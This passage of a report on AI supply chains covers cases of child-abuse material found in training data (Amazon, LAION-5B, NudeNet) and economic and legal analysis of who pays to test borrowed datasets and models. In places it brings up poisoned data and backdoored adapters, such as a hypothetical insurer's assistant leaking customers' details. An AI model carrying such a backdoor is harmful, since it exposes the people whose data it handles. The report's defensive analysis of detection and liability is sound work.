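Gaps in the records matter most after something has gone wrong. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of who bears the harm from AI supply chains, warns that poor record-keeping makes it hard to find where a failure began or who can fix it. Each company can then plausibly blame another. If the insurer's assistant started leaking customers' details, the laboratory, the dataset's publisher and the adapter's author could all deny responsibility, and the insurer might have no document to prove any of them wrong.

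## Cases of contaminated training data and the search for its source

The best-documented searches for the source of contaminated training data concern CSAM, because testers can match files against lists of known images and US law requires many companies to report what they find. Three such cases, at Amazon, in LAION-5B and in a smaller dataset called NudeNet, have enough public detail to follow events from the discovery to what happened to the finder.

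### Amazon's 1.1 million reports

Amazon trains large models partly on pictures and videos from the public web. Before training, it compares these files with a database of known abuse images and removes any that match. It also reports the matches to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that Congress established to collect tips about child abuse and pass them to law enforcement. Pfefferkorn writes in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (2026) that Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024, about 84 a day, and 380,000 in the first half of 2025, more than 2,000 a day.

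NCMEC's reporting form has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI", and Amazon ticked it on all 380,000 of its reports. In July 2025 the *New York Times* published NCMEC's total of 485,000 AI-related reports for the half-year, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the newspaper ran a correction the next day, saying that the total also included attempts to create such images. That explanation was still wrong for most of the reports, and for six months journalists treated the figure as a count of AI-generated images. The press release for a Senate bill on keeping CSAM out of AI models also relied on it.

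*Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (Bloomberg Law, 29 January 2026) gave the true explanation. The Star published the full text as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*. Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. An automatic tool had matched files in its training data against known pictures of real victims. At least 78% of the half-year's "Generative AI" reports therefore did not concern AI-generated images.

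Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's tipline, complained instead that Amazon had provided almost no information about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. Without that, NCMEC could not get the images taken down or help the police find anyone, and it had told Amazon that the reports were "inactionable". Other companies had sent only a handful of reports from their AI work, but those had enough detail to follow up. An NCMEC contact told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports didn't even include the file or its hash.

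Amazon replied that the data came from third parties and that it did not have the details an investigator would need. In a statement to Engadget, reported in *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, the company said it had warned NCMEC of this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024, and had kept the channel separate so that these reports would not dilute its more useful ones. It also said it had deliberately set the scanner's threshold loosely to avoid missing anything, and acknowledged that this produced a high percentage of false positives.

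How high became clear in April. Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Amazon on 8 April 2026 to ask about the reports. Amazon (2026) answered on 22 April that it had detected 1,098,047 instances of possible CSAM in 2025 and removed them all before training. Human reviewers had since confirmed 4,376. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports and gave NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed files where it had them. The precision of the scan was therefore

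4,376 / 1,098,047 ≈ 0.40%,

or one genuine file in every 251 reports.

The false positive rate may still have been low. Amazon's letter doesn't give the total number of files scanned, but if it was five billion, about as many as in LAION-5B, the scanner would have wrongly flagged only one clean file in 4,600.

The loose threshold made sense for cleaning the data, because a developer with billions of pictures loses almost nothing by deleting a harmless one and has good reason not to train on an illegal one. But Amazon used the same threshold to decide what to report, and a false report takes up the recipient's time. At ten seconds per file, one person would need about a year and a half of full-time work to look through 1.1 million files. Amazon reported the files before reviewing them, which left that work to NCMEC. NCMEC didn't have the files, so it couldn't review them, and nobody outside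 Amazon could pick out the 4,376 genuine reports.

Amazon as a whole made 1,120,171 reports of suspected CSAM in 2025, according to its transparency report. The training-data scan produced 98% of them but only 17% of the 26,500 that Amazon counts as confirmed.

Amazon's claim that it lacked the details to make its reports useful is harder to judge. In January it said it did not have the data, but by April it had supplied at least some web addresses. It didn't explain the change in its letter. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Grassley accused Amazon of intentionally designing its systems not to collect information. Alternatively, the addresses could have been in Amazon's records all along, somewhere the automatic reports didn't draw on.

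Pfefferkorn criticised both organisations. She thought Amazon should not have knowingly flooded NCMEC with reports that were useless at best, and that it would have prevented the misunderstanding if it had explained at the start, in a few sentences, what it was scanning and how. But NCMEC designed the form. It had known since at least February 2025 that companies ticked the "Generative AI" box for very different reasons, including AI-generated pictures, prompts asking for them, and old pictures found in training data, and it still published the totals without a breakdown. She also asked why NCMEC had not found out what was behind a 25-fold increase from Amazon, which helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board.

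NCMEC told her that it was rebuilding its reporting system, but that the usefulness of any form depends on what companies choose to enter. It also said it had learned about the false positives only a week before Bloomberg's article. Amazon says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would lack detail, which is different from saying that nearly all of them would be wrong.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon now has people confirm matches from the public web before it reports them, and its reports include the file, its name and its source address. The committee credits Grassley's oversight for the change. No one has reported that Amazon had to change how it scans, so it could probably have done this from the start if it had paid reviewers.

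### LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.85 billion links to pictures on the web. Each link comes with a caption and a few scores, such as the estimated likelihood that the picture is sexually explicit. LAION, the non-profit that compiled the list, filtered it itself before releasing it. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports that LAION's leaders had known since 2021 that child sexual abuse material (CSAM) might get into their datasets.

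Other people also suspected that the dataset contained child abuse images. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, an interview with Hendrix (2023), David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, said nobody had checked because searching for such images is illegal and anyone who found one would have had to report it. Around September 2023, someone who had tried and failed to get action taken brought the problem to Stanford. *A widely used AI image training database contained explicit pictures of children* (Jones, 2023) describes this person as another researcher, who had noticed suspicious words in the captions. None of the researcher's examples matched a known abuse image, but Thiel decided to test the dataset more thoroughly.

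His team had to do this without collecting the pictures. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several kinds of search:

1. The team chose links with suspicious captions or high scores for explicit content.
2. They sent each link to PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash-matching service, which fetched the picture and compared it with known abuse images. Stanford didn't download it.
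3. They passed the matching links to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose staff are allowed to look at such pictures and could rule out mistakes.
4. LAION-5B comes with a numerical summary of what each picture shows. The team used these to find the pictures most similar in content to the confirmed ones, which gave them hundreds of thousands of new links to send to PhotoDNA.
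5. For pictures that PhotoDNA did not recognise, they ran a classifier from the child-safety non-profit Thorn in a temporary cloud environment, and C3P checked the highest-scoring results.

They also compared exact hashes of the pictures with a list from NCMEC. LAION had calculated the hashes in early 2023 as a precaution against the poisoning attack that Carlini and colleagues had described, but the hashes also helped to find a different kind of contamination.

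The team could not send every link to PhotoDNA because the service accepted about five requests a second by default, and at that rate the whole list would have taken 37 years. They found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008. About 30% of the links they tried no longer worked, so they could not check some of the pictures that developers had trained on. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

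LAION (2024) disputes the higher estimates. It compared its hashes with 16.2 million from C3P and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with more from Thiel, and found 2,236 matches, including Stanford's 1,008. LAION calls this a strict upper bound, but it is one only for exact copies of pictures on those lists. It is also lower than Stanford's count of 3,226 suspected instances, though some of those may have been innocent.

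A university group designed and ran the search of LAION-5B, and charities reviewed the matches. Stability AI, the dataset's most prominent user, did not do the testing, although it had funded LAION-5B's development and Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of it. Thiel thought LAION could have filtered out every known image while building the dataset if it had consulted a child-safety organisation.

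Tracing the source was comparatively easy because a list of links records where each picture came from. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that the sources included mainstream social media and popular adult sites. The researchers sent the links to NCMEC and C3P so they could have the pictures removed. LAION later expressed alarm that about 1,000 links to known material had still worked more than a year after it assembled the dataset.

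LAION says it learned of the findings from Bloomberg one day before Stanford published them, and it withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. It complained that Stanford had known for weeks or months, and that security researchers normally tell the people responsible first so they can act before the news is public. The complaint is reasonable, although an earlier attempt to get action had failed, and it is unclear from the accounts whom the original researcher had approached.

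If LAION had deleted only the links to illegal pictures, anyone with the old list could have found those links by comparing it with the new one. So for the cleaned version, released in August 2024, LAION removed the 2,236 links along with about 65 million others that had very high scores for explicit content and suspicious captions. Only about one in 29,000 of the removed links was a match, so comparing the lists does little to identify the illegal pictures. People who still had the old dataset could make the same comparison to clean their own copies.

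LAION urged them to do so or delete the data, but nobody could force them to, and no central body had a list of copies. A laboratory that downloaded the images early could also have pictures that have since disappeared from the web.

Models already trained on the data were even harder to deal with. Thiel estimated that there were probably thousands based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and he wanted hosting sites to stop distributing those without safety measures. At the end of December 2023, he knew of no site that had removed any. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, an older version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had called the most popular model for explicit images, stayed on Hugging Face until the company Runway removed it in August 2024. Its removal did not affect copies that people had already downloaded or models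 they had built from it.

Thiel's report says the illegal pictures probably had some influence on these models, but how much is uncertain. An image generator can also combine what it has learned separately about children and about adult sexual activity, so removing the 1,008 pictures and retraining would not by itself have made the models safe.

### NudeNet

NudeNet contains more than 700,000 pictures from social media, image-hosting services and adult websites. Researchers use it to build software that detects nudity. Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, had offered it since June 2019.

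In 2025 an independent developer named Mark Russo unzipped a research dataset into his Google Drive to test a nudity detector he was building. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*, which Poliverso reposted in full, reports what happened next as Russo described it. Google soon suspended his account for material involving child sexual abuse, and on 31 July he lost access to 14 years of email and to the services that ran his apps and handled their advertising. He appealed the same day, explaining that the pictures came from the dataset, which he had believed contained only adults. Google rejected this appeal and another one.

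Russo also reported the dataset to NCMEC and C3P. C3P examined it and sent a removal notice to Academic Torrents, which took the dataset down. C3P's findings became public on 22 October 2025 (Taylor, 2025, *Dataset used to train AI models contains child sex abuse images*). After 404 Media covered them, Russo contacted the outlet to say he had supplied the tip. When 404 Media asked Google about his case, Google investigated again and restored the account. Google said the account had contained CSAM, but that its review should have recognised the upload as non-malicious.

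Google suspended Russo before he reported the dataset, so the report was not the reason. He learned that something was wrong from the suspension. *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* (Jasper, 2022) had described Google's usual practice as removing such material, reporting it and often suspending the account. Russo named the dataset in his first appeal, so Google had that information from 31 July, but it was C3P that got the dataset taken down.

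The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) reports in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* that it found nearly 680 images it knew or suspected were abuse material or otherwise harmful pictures of minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims. C3P searched only for material it already knew about, so the dataset may have contained more.

Even so, about one picture in 1,000 was bad, compared with one confirmed picture in 5.8 million for LAION-5B. By the spot-check formula, someone looking at 3,100 random pictures would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one. The dataset was online for six years, and C3P found more than 250 academic works that had cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 that C3P examined, 13 had used the pictures and 29 the classifier. Many of those researchers may never have looked at the pictures,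 or may not have been able to tell a teenager from an adult. Russo is the only user 404 Media knows of whose report led to an investigation.

### What followed each discovery

| | Amazon | LAION-5B | NudeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested | Amazon | Stanford, with Microsoft's service and several child-safety organisations | Google's automatic scan, then C3P |
| What prompted it | Amazon's policy of checking web data before training | A tip from another researcher | Russo's upload, then his tip to C3P |
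| Was the source traced? | Not at first; later, to web addresses where available | Yes, to web addresses | To the hosting site; C3P named only the types of website the pictures came from |
| Were other users told? | No warning reported | Yes, through the press and LAION's website | Only through C3P's announcement and the press |
| What the finder gained or lost | Cleaner training data, then public criticism and a Senate inquiry | A widely reported study, and a complaint from LAION | Russo lost his accounts for months and regained them after a journalist asked |

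Amazon did the most testing and received the most criticism, including a letter from a senator. It was criticized for sending more than a million unchecked reports without identifying the source of the material. Google and OpenAI also scanned training data and reported possible CSAM, and NCMEC praised the detail it got from companies other than Amazon. A company that had never scanned its data would have avoided such criticism because it would have had nothing to report.

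Russo's experience is more discouraging for a small developer. He had no access to the lists that Amazon and Stanford used, and he lost his accounts because he put the data where a large company would scan it. If the insurer borrows a set of pictures, it should have them checked before an engineer copies them to the cloud account the business runs on.

### Why cases cannot give a rate

Three cases in about two years might suggest that contaminated datasets are rare, but the number of public cases depends on much more than the amount of contamination. Roughly,

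public cases = N × p × s × d × q,

where N is the number of datasets in use, p is the share that are contaminated, s is the share of those that somebody tests, d is the detection rate, and q is the share of discoveries that become public. Suppose there are 1,000 datasets. Three public cases could mean that three were contaminated and somebody found and announced every one. They could equally mean that 600 were contaminated, somebody tested a tenth of those, the tests caught half, and a tenth of the discoveries became public. These numbers are invented, but nothing in the three cases rules either of them out.

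There are signs that q is well below one. Google and OpenAI disclosed their finds to Bloomberg but did not publicly identify the datasets. Meta would not comment on whether it had found any such material, and Anthropic said it had not reported any from its training data. David Rust-Smith, a data scientist at Thorn, said some of the biggest companies had wanted to use Thorn's tools on their training data, but he would not name them. Some of those scans presumably found such material.

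A developer who finds a bad file can delete it without leaving a record for researchers to count. If the file is CSAM, the reporting duty means that NCMEC may at least learn of it. A developer who finds poisoned text or a backdoored adapter has no shared list to check it against and usually no duty to report it, so even fewer of those discoveries are likely to become public.

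## Economic models of who pays for detection

A developer who tests a borrowed model or dataset pays for the whole test, but much of the benefit goes to others who use the same files. If the test finds contamination, the developer may have to pay again to fix it. Economists and legal scholars have studied both problems for decades, mostly in consumer products and corporate crime.

### A worked example

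Every number in this example is invented. A thorough test of a popular model costs $20,000. The model is contaminated with probability 1%, the test finds contamination 80% of the time, and each company that uses a contaminated model would lose $500,000. The test therefore saves one user, on average,

0.01 × 0.80 × $500,000 = $4,000.

A company that considers only its own interests won't spend $20,000 on a test that saves it $4,000. But if 50 companies use the same model, one test is worth $200,000 to them together, provided that whoever runs it tells the others the result. They should split the cost of a single test, at $400 each. Fifty separate tests would cost $1 million and mostly repeat one another.

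However, each company does better still by letting the other 49 pay and publish the result, which economists call free-riding. If all 50 companies wait for somebody else, nobody runs the test, even though each would have gained from sharing it.

Free-riding matters less when tests are cheap, because a single user will buy any equally good test that costs less than $4,000. At Xiao and Aranguri's published rates, ranking the insurer's conversations would cost at most $66, plus the cost of the training runs. Reading 3,000 of them at one a minute would cost $1,500 at an assumed wage of $30 an hour. The cost of testing a finished model is harder to estimate, because the published running times for TrojAI's weight-analysis system leave out the cost of building the labelled models used to train it.

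### Whose effort counts

How much damage free-riding does depends on how the efforts of different people combine. The economist Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, compares systems whose reliability depends on everyone's total effort, on the least effort anyone makes (the weakest link), or on the greatest effort anyone makes (the best shot). In his model, party i chooses an effort x<sub>i</sub> to maximise

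v<sub>i</sub>P − c<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>,

where P is the probability that the system works, v<sub>i</sub> is what a working system is worth to that party, and c<sub>i</sub> is the cost of each unit of effort.

All three cases occur in contamination testing. A published test of a base model is a best shot, because one good test protects everyone who downloads that model. Scans by several security companies are closer to total effort if each finds problems the others miss. The insurer's assistant resembles a weakest link, because a backdoor in the Spanish adapter can compromise it no matter how carefully the laboratory tested the base model.

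When detection depends on total effort, each party would test until the next unit of effort costs more than it is worth to that party alone. The party with the highest value relative to its cost therefore does all the testing, and the rest free-ride. That party may not be the one that could test at the lowest cost. If all users are identical, 50 of them together do no more testing than one would alone, although the ideal amount rises with each additional user. The best-shot case works the same way.

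In the weakest-link case, the party with the lowest value relative to its cost sets the level of effort for everyone, because nobody gains by doing more than that party. Identical parties can reach the ideal level without outside pressure, but they can also get stuck at a lower one because each matches the others' low effort. The insurer's suppliers are not identical, and the stranger who made the adapter probably has the least reason to test it. The insurer can avoid depending on the stranger only by running its own tests on the adapter.

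Varian also finds that when reliability depends on total effort, a system is never more reliable if one party acts before another than if they act at the same time, and it may be less reliable. The party that moves first can do nothing and leave the work to someone who will then find it worthwhile. AI supply chains have this structure, because a laboratory releases its model before its customers decide whether to test it.

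Adding more checkers may not help. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, argues that a system with more redundancy can be less reliable because of free-riding. A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each user stands to lose $5 million, so that the $20,000 test is worth $40,000 to any one of them. A single user will certainly run it. If there are n users who can't coordinate, and each tests at random with the probability that leaves all of them indifferent, the chance that nobody tests is

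(20,000 / 40,000)<sup>n/(n−1)</sup>.

That is 25% for two users and 49% for 50. Customers in Balayn and colleagues' interviews took this kind of risk when they felt reassured because another company already used a service.

### The cost of knowing

Suppose the developer who runs the $20,000 test must spend $2 million to recall its product if the test finds contamination. The test leads to a recall with probability 0.01 × 0.80, which adds $16,000 to its expected cost and brings the total to $36,000. The test would still be well worth its cost to the 50 users together, but the developer now has even less reason to run it.

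The test adds the full $16,000 only if the fault would otherwise stay hidden. If the fault would come to light anyway half the time and lead to the same recall, the test adds $8,000. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test would flag a clean model slightly more often than a contaminated one, and recalling the product after every false alarm would add another $19,800. Amazon's scan, which produced about 250 false reports for each confirmed file, shows why it is important to check a flag before acting on it.

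A duty to tell customers about bad results can discourage testing even without a recall. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) reached the paradoxical conclusion that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Their model assumes that testing is free. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested the product and disliked the result, so the seller may as well test and publish, whereas under mandatory disclosure buyers infer that a silent seller doesn't know the product's quality, which is better for the seller.

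Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, extended the argument to tests that cost money. In an invented example, a buyer will pay $100,000 for a model, minus the harm the buyer expects from it. Half of all models are clean, and the other half would each do $60,000 of harm.

If suppliers must disclose what they know, buyers assume that a silent supplier hasn't tested, and offer $70,000. A supplier that tests is equally likely to get $100,000 or $40,000, which also averages $70,000, so testing doesn't raise its expected revenue.

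If disclosure is voluntary, suppliers with bad results don't disclose them. Suppose half the suppliers test, and half of those find harm. The suppliers who disclose nothing are the half that didn't test and the quarter that tested and found harm, and their models do $40,000 of harm on average. Buyers therefore offer $60,000 for a model without a test result. A clean result raises that price by $40,000, and the supplier can withhold a bad one, so at even odds the test is worth $20,000 to the supplier on average.

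In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, suppliers can also adjust their prices to what they learn, so testing is still worth something to them under mandatory disclosure, but always less than without it. If disclosure is mandatory and demand is linear, the supplier gets exactly half of what the information is worth to society.

This doesn't make voluntary disclosure better overall. In the example, buyers pay $60,000 for bad models worth $40,000, and suppliers who never tested get less than their models are worth. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better and say they found no simple condition that determines which. Their result also requires that buyers can't tell whether a supplier has tested, that a supplier can prove a good result, and that the authorities can at least sometimes discover a hidden result.

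Liability changes the result. Under strict liability, a supplier pays for any harm its product does, regardless of what it knew or how careful it was. Buyers who expect full compensation don't care about test results, so a disclosure duty no longer affects testing. The supplier still wants to know the risk so it can set its price. Under negligence, a supplier pays only if it took too little care in making the product. Careful suppliers escape liability, and the disclosure duty discourages testing as before. For contamination, the assumption of full compensation is doubtful because money can't undo some harms, such as the leak of medical records.

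### Liability that discourages looking

A company may also avoid investigating itself because the investigation could produce evidence against it. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, analysed this problem for companies that are liable for their employees' crimes. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, illustrate it with a company that can either monitor its staff or not:

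| | Offences | Chance that each comes to light | Expected fines, at F per offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 5 | 1/5 | F |
| Monitoring | 3 | 1/2 | 1.5F |

Monitoring prevents two offences, but it makes the other three much easier for the authorities to discover. The company's expected fines rise by half, so it won't monitor. Increasing F gives it even more reason not to.

More generally, if monitoring costs M and changes the number of offences from n<sub>0</sub> to n<sub>1</sub> and the chance of detection from p<sub>0</sub> to p<sub>1</sub>, the company will monitor only if

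F(n<sub>0</sub>p<sub>0</sub> − n<sub>1</sub>p<sub>1</sub>) > M.

When monitoring prevents enough offences, a large fine can satisfy this condition. But Arlen and Kraakman show that the fine must then be larger than the one that would make the company pay for exactly the harm it causes, so the company spends too much on other precautions and produces too little. The perverse effect also depends on the fine being fixed and on a real chance that the authorities will obtain the company's findings, for example by subpoena.

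These conditions fit some contamination tests better than others. A developer who screens data before training can delete any contamination it finds, leaving no contaminated product to answer for. A developer who tests a model already in customers' hands can't undo past harm, and the test report may show when the developer learned of the contamination. The theory therefore predicts that fear of liability will discourage tests after release more than tests before training. Testing also has less deterrent benefit than monitoring employees, because it is unlikely to deter a stranger who poisons public data.

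### Three remedies

The most direct remedy is a duty to test. Polinsky and Shavell agree that disclosure should be mandatory if the government can also control how much firms test, since firms could not then avoid disclosure by choosing not to test. But regulators know too little to specify every useful test. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, for example, but not with a heavier one. An AI rule could similarly require a malware scan but no check for backdoors in the parameters. The standard matters too. *Test Design*, a study of certification, finds that sellers who choose their own tests tend to prefer simple pass-or-fail ones, and that a higher standard could give buyers better information while reducing spending on tests.

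Courts can enforce a similar duty by making a company liable only if it failed to monitor. If the fine in the table is twice the cost of monitoring, a company that doesn't monitor expects to pay 5 × 2M / 5 = 2M, while one that does pays only M. Arlen and Kraakman warn that this works well only if courts can tell how much monitoring is enough. That is hard for backdoor testing, where experts disagree about which tests work. But Arlen and Kraakman argue that even a badly defined duty will produce some monitoring, while strict liability may produce none. A company that meets the duty also doesn't pay for the harm it still causes, so it may sell too much of a risky product.

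For that reason they prefer a combination, in which a company always pays something but pays less if it monitors and reports what it finds. The discount must be large enough to make up for the extra offences that monitoring reveals. Suppose the full fine is $1 million and monitoring costs $100,000. With the numbers in the table, a company that doesn't monitor expects to pay $1 million. One that does expects to pay one and a half reduced fines plus $100,000, so it gains only if the reduced fine is below $600,000, a discount of more than 40%.

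The third remedy is strict liability, which applies regardless of what the supplier knew. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, it keeps disclosure duties from discouraging tests, but in Arlen's it can stop companies from looking. The results differ because Polinsky and Shavell assume that the supplier always pays for harm, so ignorance saves it nothing, whereas Arlen assumes that some offences never come to light unless the company looks for them. Strict liability should therefore work better for a virus that visibly wipes a customer's files than for a backdoor that leaks data unnoticed.

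### The least-cost avoider

None of these rules determines which company in the supply chain should be liable. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, known as the least-cost avoider. Varian's model supports this when reliability depends on total effort. If the company that can test most cheaply must pay for everyone else's losses, it has a reason to do the right amount of testing. But Varian notes, citing Shavell, that the rule is correct only in rather special circumstances. In the weakest-link case, where several parties must all take care, a negligence rule with a standard for each works better.

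The cheapest tester is also different for different kinds of contamination:

| Party | What it can check most cheaply | What it can't easily check | Likely ability to pay damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset maker | Sources and illegal files, during collection | How models trained on the data will behave | Often low, since many are individuals or non-profits |
| Hub | Malicious code, once for all users | Learned backdoors in millions of models | Limited compared with the harm that all its files could do |
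| Model maker | Training data and parameters | What other people's adapters add | High for a large laboratory, low for a stranger |
| Deployer | The assembled product, with its real settings | The data used for pretraining | Varies, but customers know whom to sue |

The hub is the natural choice for detecting malicious code because it already handles every file. But even a wealthy hub could not thoroughly test every model for learned backdoors. At a hypothetical price of $20,000 per model, testing the 2.67 million models that Wu and colleagues counted would cost about $53 billion.

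The party best placed to test may be unable to pay damages. Suppose the stranger who made the Spanish adapter has only $10,000. If the adapter harms 50 companies, the total loss is $25 million, but the stranger can lose at most $10,000. A test that finds contamination 80% of the time would therefore save the stranger only $80 on average. The $20,000 test would be worth buying only if the stranger had at least $2.5 million to lose. Excusing suppliers who test from all liability would raise the stranger's average saving only to $100. Making the deployer liable may be more effective, since the deployer can refuse untested adapters or pay for the test itself.

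### Models of AI supply chains

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, modelled the relationship between a laboratory that makes a general model and a specialist company that adapts it. The two agree how to divide the revenue, then the laboratory develops the model to some level of performance, and the specialist decides whether to improve it further. Each knows the other's costs. Depending on costs and revenue, the specialist contributes some work, free-rides by selling the model unchanged, or stays out of the market. The analysis covers performance rather than testing, but it shows that free-riding can be a company's best choice even under a contract that both sides accept.

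In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) added safety and a regulator. In the simplest version, the laboratory raises safety from zero to β<sub>0</sub> and the specialist raises it to β<sub>1</sub>. If the laboratory's share of the revenue is δ, and all the cost and revenue constants equal 1, their profits are

laboratory: δβ<sub>1</sub> − β<sub>0</sub><sup>2</sup>

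specialist: (1 − δ)β<sub>1</sub> − (β<sub>1</sub> − β<sub>0</sub>)<sup>2</sup>.

The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both. The table applies the model's equations to two companies that split the revenue equally. The minimums in the second and fourth rows come from the paper's examples.

| Minimum safety required | Laboratory's safety work | Final safety | Laboratory's profit | Specialist's profit |
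|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Laboratory 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A weak rule for the specialist alone makes the product less safe than no rule. The laboratory knows the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever happens, so it stops spending on safety and leaves the specialist to do all the work. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for costs of this form, some weak rule has this effect however the companies divide the revenue, unless one takes all of it. The rule can't reduce safety if it requires at least as much as the companies would have provided without it.

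Regulating both companies helps because neither can trust the other's promises. Both would earn more if both did extra safety work, but once the laboratory has done its share, the specialist gains by doing less than it agreed. A legal minimum removes that option. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

Some of the model's assumptions fit contamination poorly. It treats safety as a single quantity that the specialist can always increase, but the insurer can't make up for a laboratory's failure to screen its pretraining data. It also assumes that revenue rises with safety, but customers usually can't tell whether a product has a backdoor. The regulator knows how safe each product is, so nobody in the model has to test anything. The warning about weak rules still seems relevant where two companies can do the same check. For example,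 if the law required only the insurer to scan adapters, suppliers would have less reason to scan their own.

Laufer and colleagues also describe an extension by Xu and others in which specialists compete and enter the market over time. More openness can backfire in that model too.

### Predictions and evidence

Researchers have tested parts of the disclosure theory outside AI. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews evidence from healthcare, education and finance on how published quality information affects consumers and sellers. Polinsky and Shavell cite Alan Mathios's empirical study of a switch from voluntary to mandatory disclosure, but that study examined consumers' choices, not whether firms tested less.

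Arlen and Kraakman offer a mathematical argument and some examples for the perverse effect of liability. In one example, prosecutors used the trading firm Princeton Newport's own records and taped telephone calls as evidence against it. The case shows that a company's monitoring can be used against it, but not that other companies stopped taping calls as a result. The AI supply-chain models use proofs and numerical simulations, without data on how real laboratories and their customers behave.

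The evidence on free-riding in AI is indirect. Many of the developers in the interviews relied on tests they assumed somebody else had run. This fits the theory, but they may not have known that the risk existed. The free scans of Hugging Face by Protect AI and JFrog are also consistent with Varian's model. He expects the parties with the most to gain relative to their costs to do the work, and the publicity perhaps puts these two companies in that position. A better test would compare how much testing is done on pretrained models with many users and on those with few. If free-riding is as severe as in Varian's model, having a hundred times as many similar users should not lead to more testing.

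## How liability and reporting law affects investigation

Economic models suggest that a duty to disclose, or the fear of a lawsuit, can make companies less willing to test. How far this applies to third-party datasets and models depends on whether, under each rule, anyone has to test, someone who finds contamination has to tell anyone, and a company is legally safer if it never looks. Many of the rules date from 2024 or later and courts have had little chance to interpret them, so most of the answers come from the wording of the laws rather than from decided cases.

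### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include programs that assess people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, but not a home insurer's question-answering assistant.

Under Article 10, the provider of a high-risk system (usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name) must keep track of where its training data came from and how people labelled and cleaned it. The provider must also check the data for bias and make it as free of errors as possible. Article 15 requires the provider to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to tampering with the training data or pretrained components. This is the closest the Act comes to a duty to test for poisoning and backdoors, but it doesn't specify a test or a detection rate. A provider that ran a scanner like Microsoft's and found nothing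 could reasonably claim to have complied, even if the scanner had missed a backdoor without a fixed trigger phrase.

These duties were to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Most systems already on sale by the applicable date are exempt until somebody significantly changes their design, which gives a company with an untested model some reason to release it before the deadline.

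Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give. The 2026 regulation made breaches of this duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The duty doesn't apply to people who publish tools or components, other than general-purpose AI models, under a free and open-source licence. A volunteer who gives away a dataset is therefore probably exempt, although the article doesn't mention datasets by name.

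Article 53 has required the makers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025, even if the model is open. An investigator can use the summary to see whether a model's maker relied on a suspect source, but it won't list every file. A company that fine-tunes a model usually doesn't have to publish a summary, because the European Commission's guidelines treat it as a model maker only if its fine-tuning used more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. The insurer's fine-tuning would use far less.

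Article 20 of the Act also creates a duty to investigate. A provider that learns its high-risk system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must immediately look for the causes and inform the authorities. This duty is also postponed. Because it begins only when the provider learns of the risk, a provider that fails to test has nothing to report under Article 20, although it breaches Article 15 if testing was appropriate.

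### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most software and hardware sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must take care that third-party components, including free ones, don't make their products insecure. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell whoever makes or maintains it and share any fix it has developed. As a result, suppliers of contaminated components could learn about the contamination from manufacturers that use them.

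Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report attacks that exploit vulnerabilities in their products. A manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an attack, details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also tell the affected users. A backdoor that a tester finds before anyone uses it doesn't trigger this duty, because the Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw.

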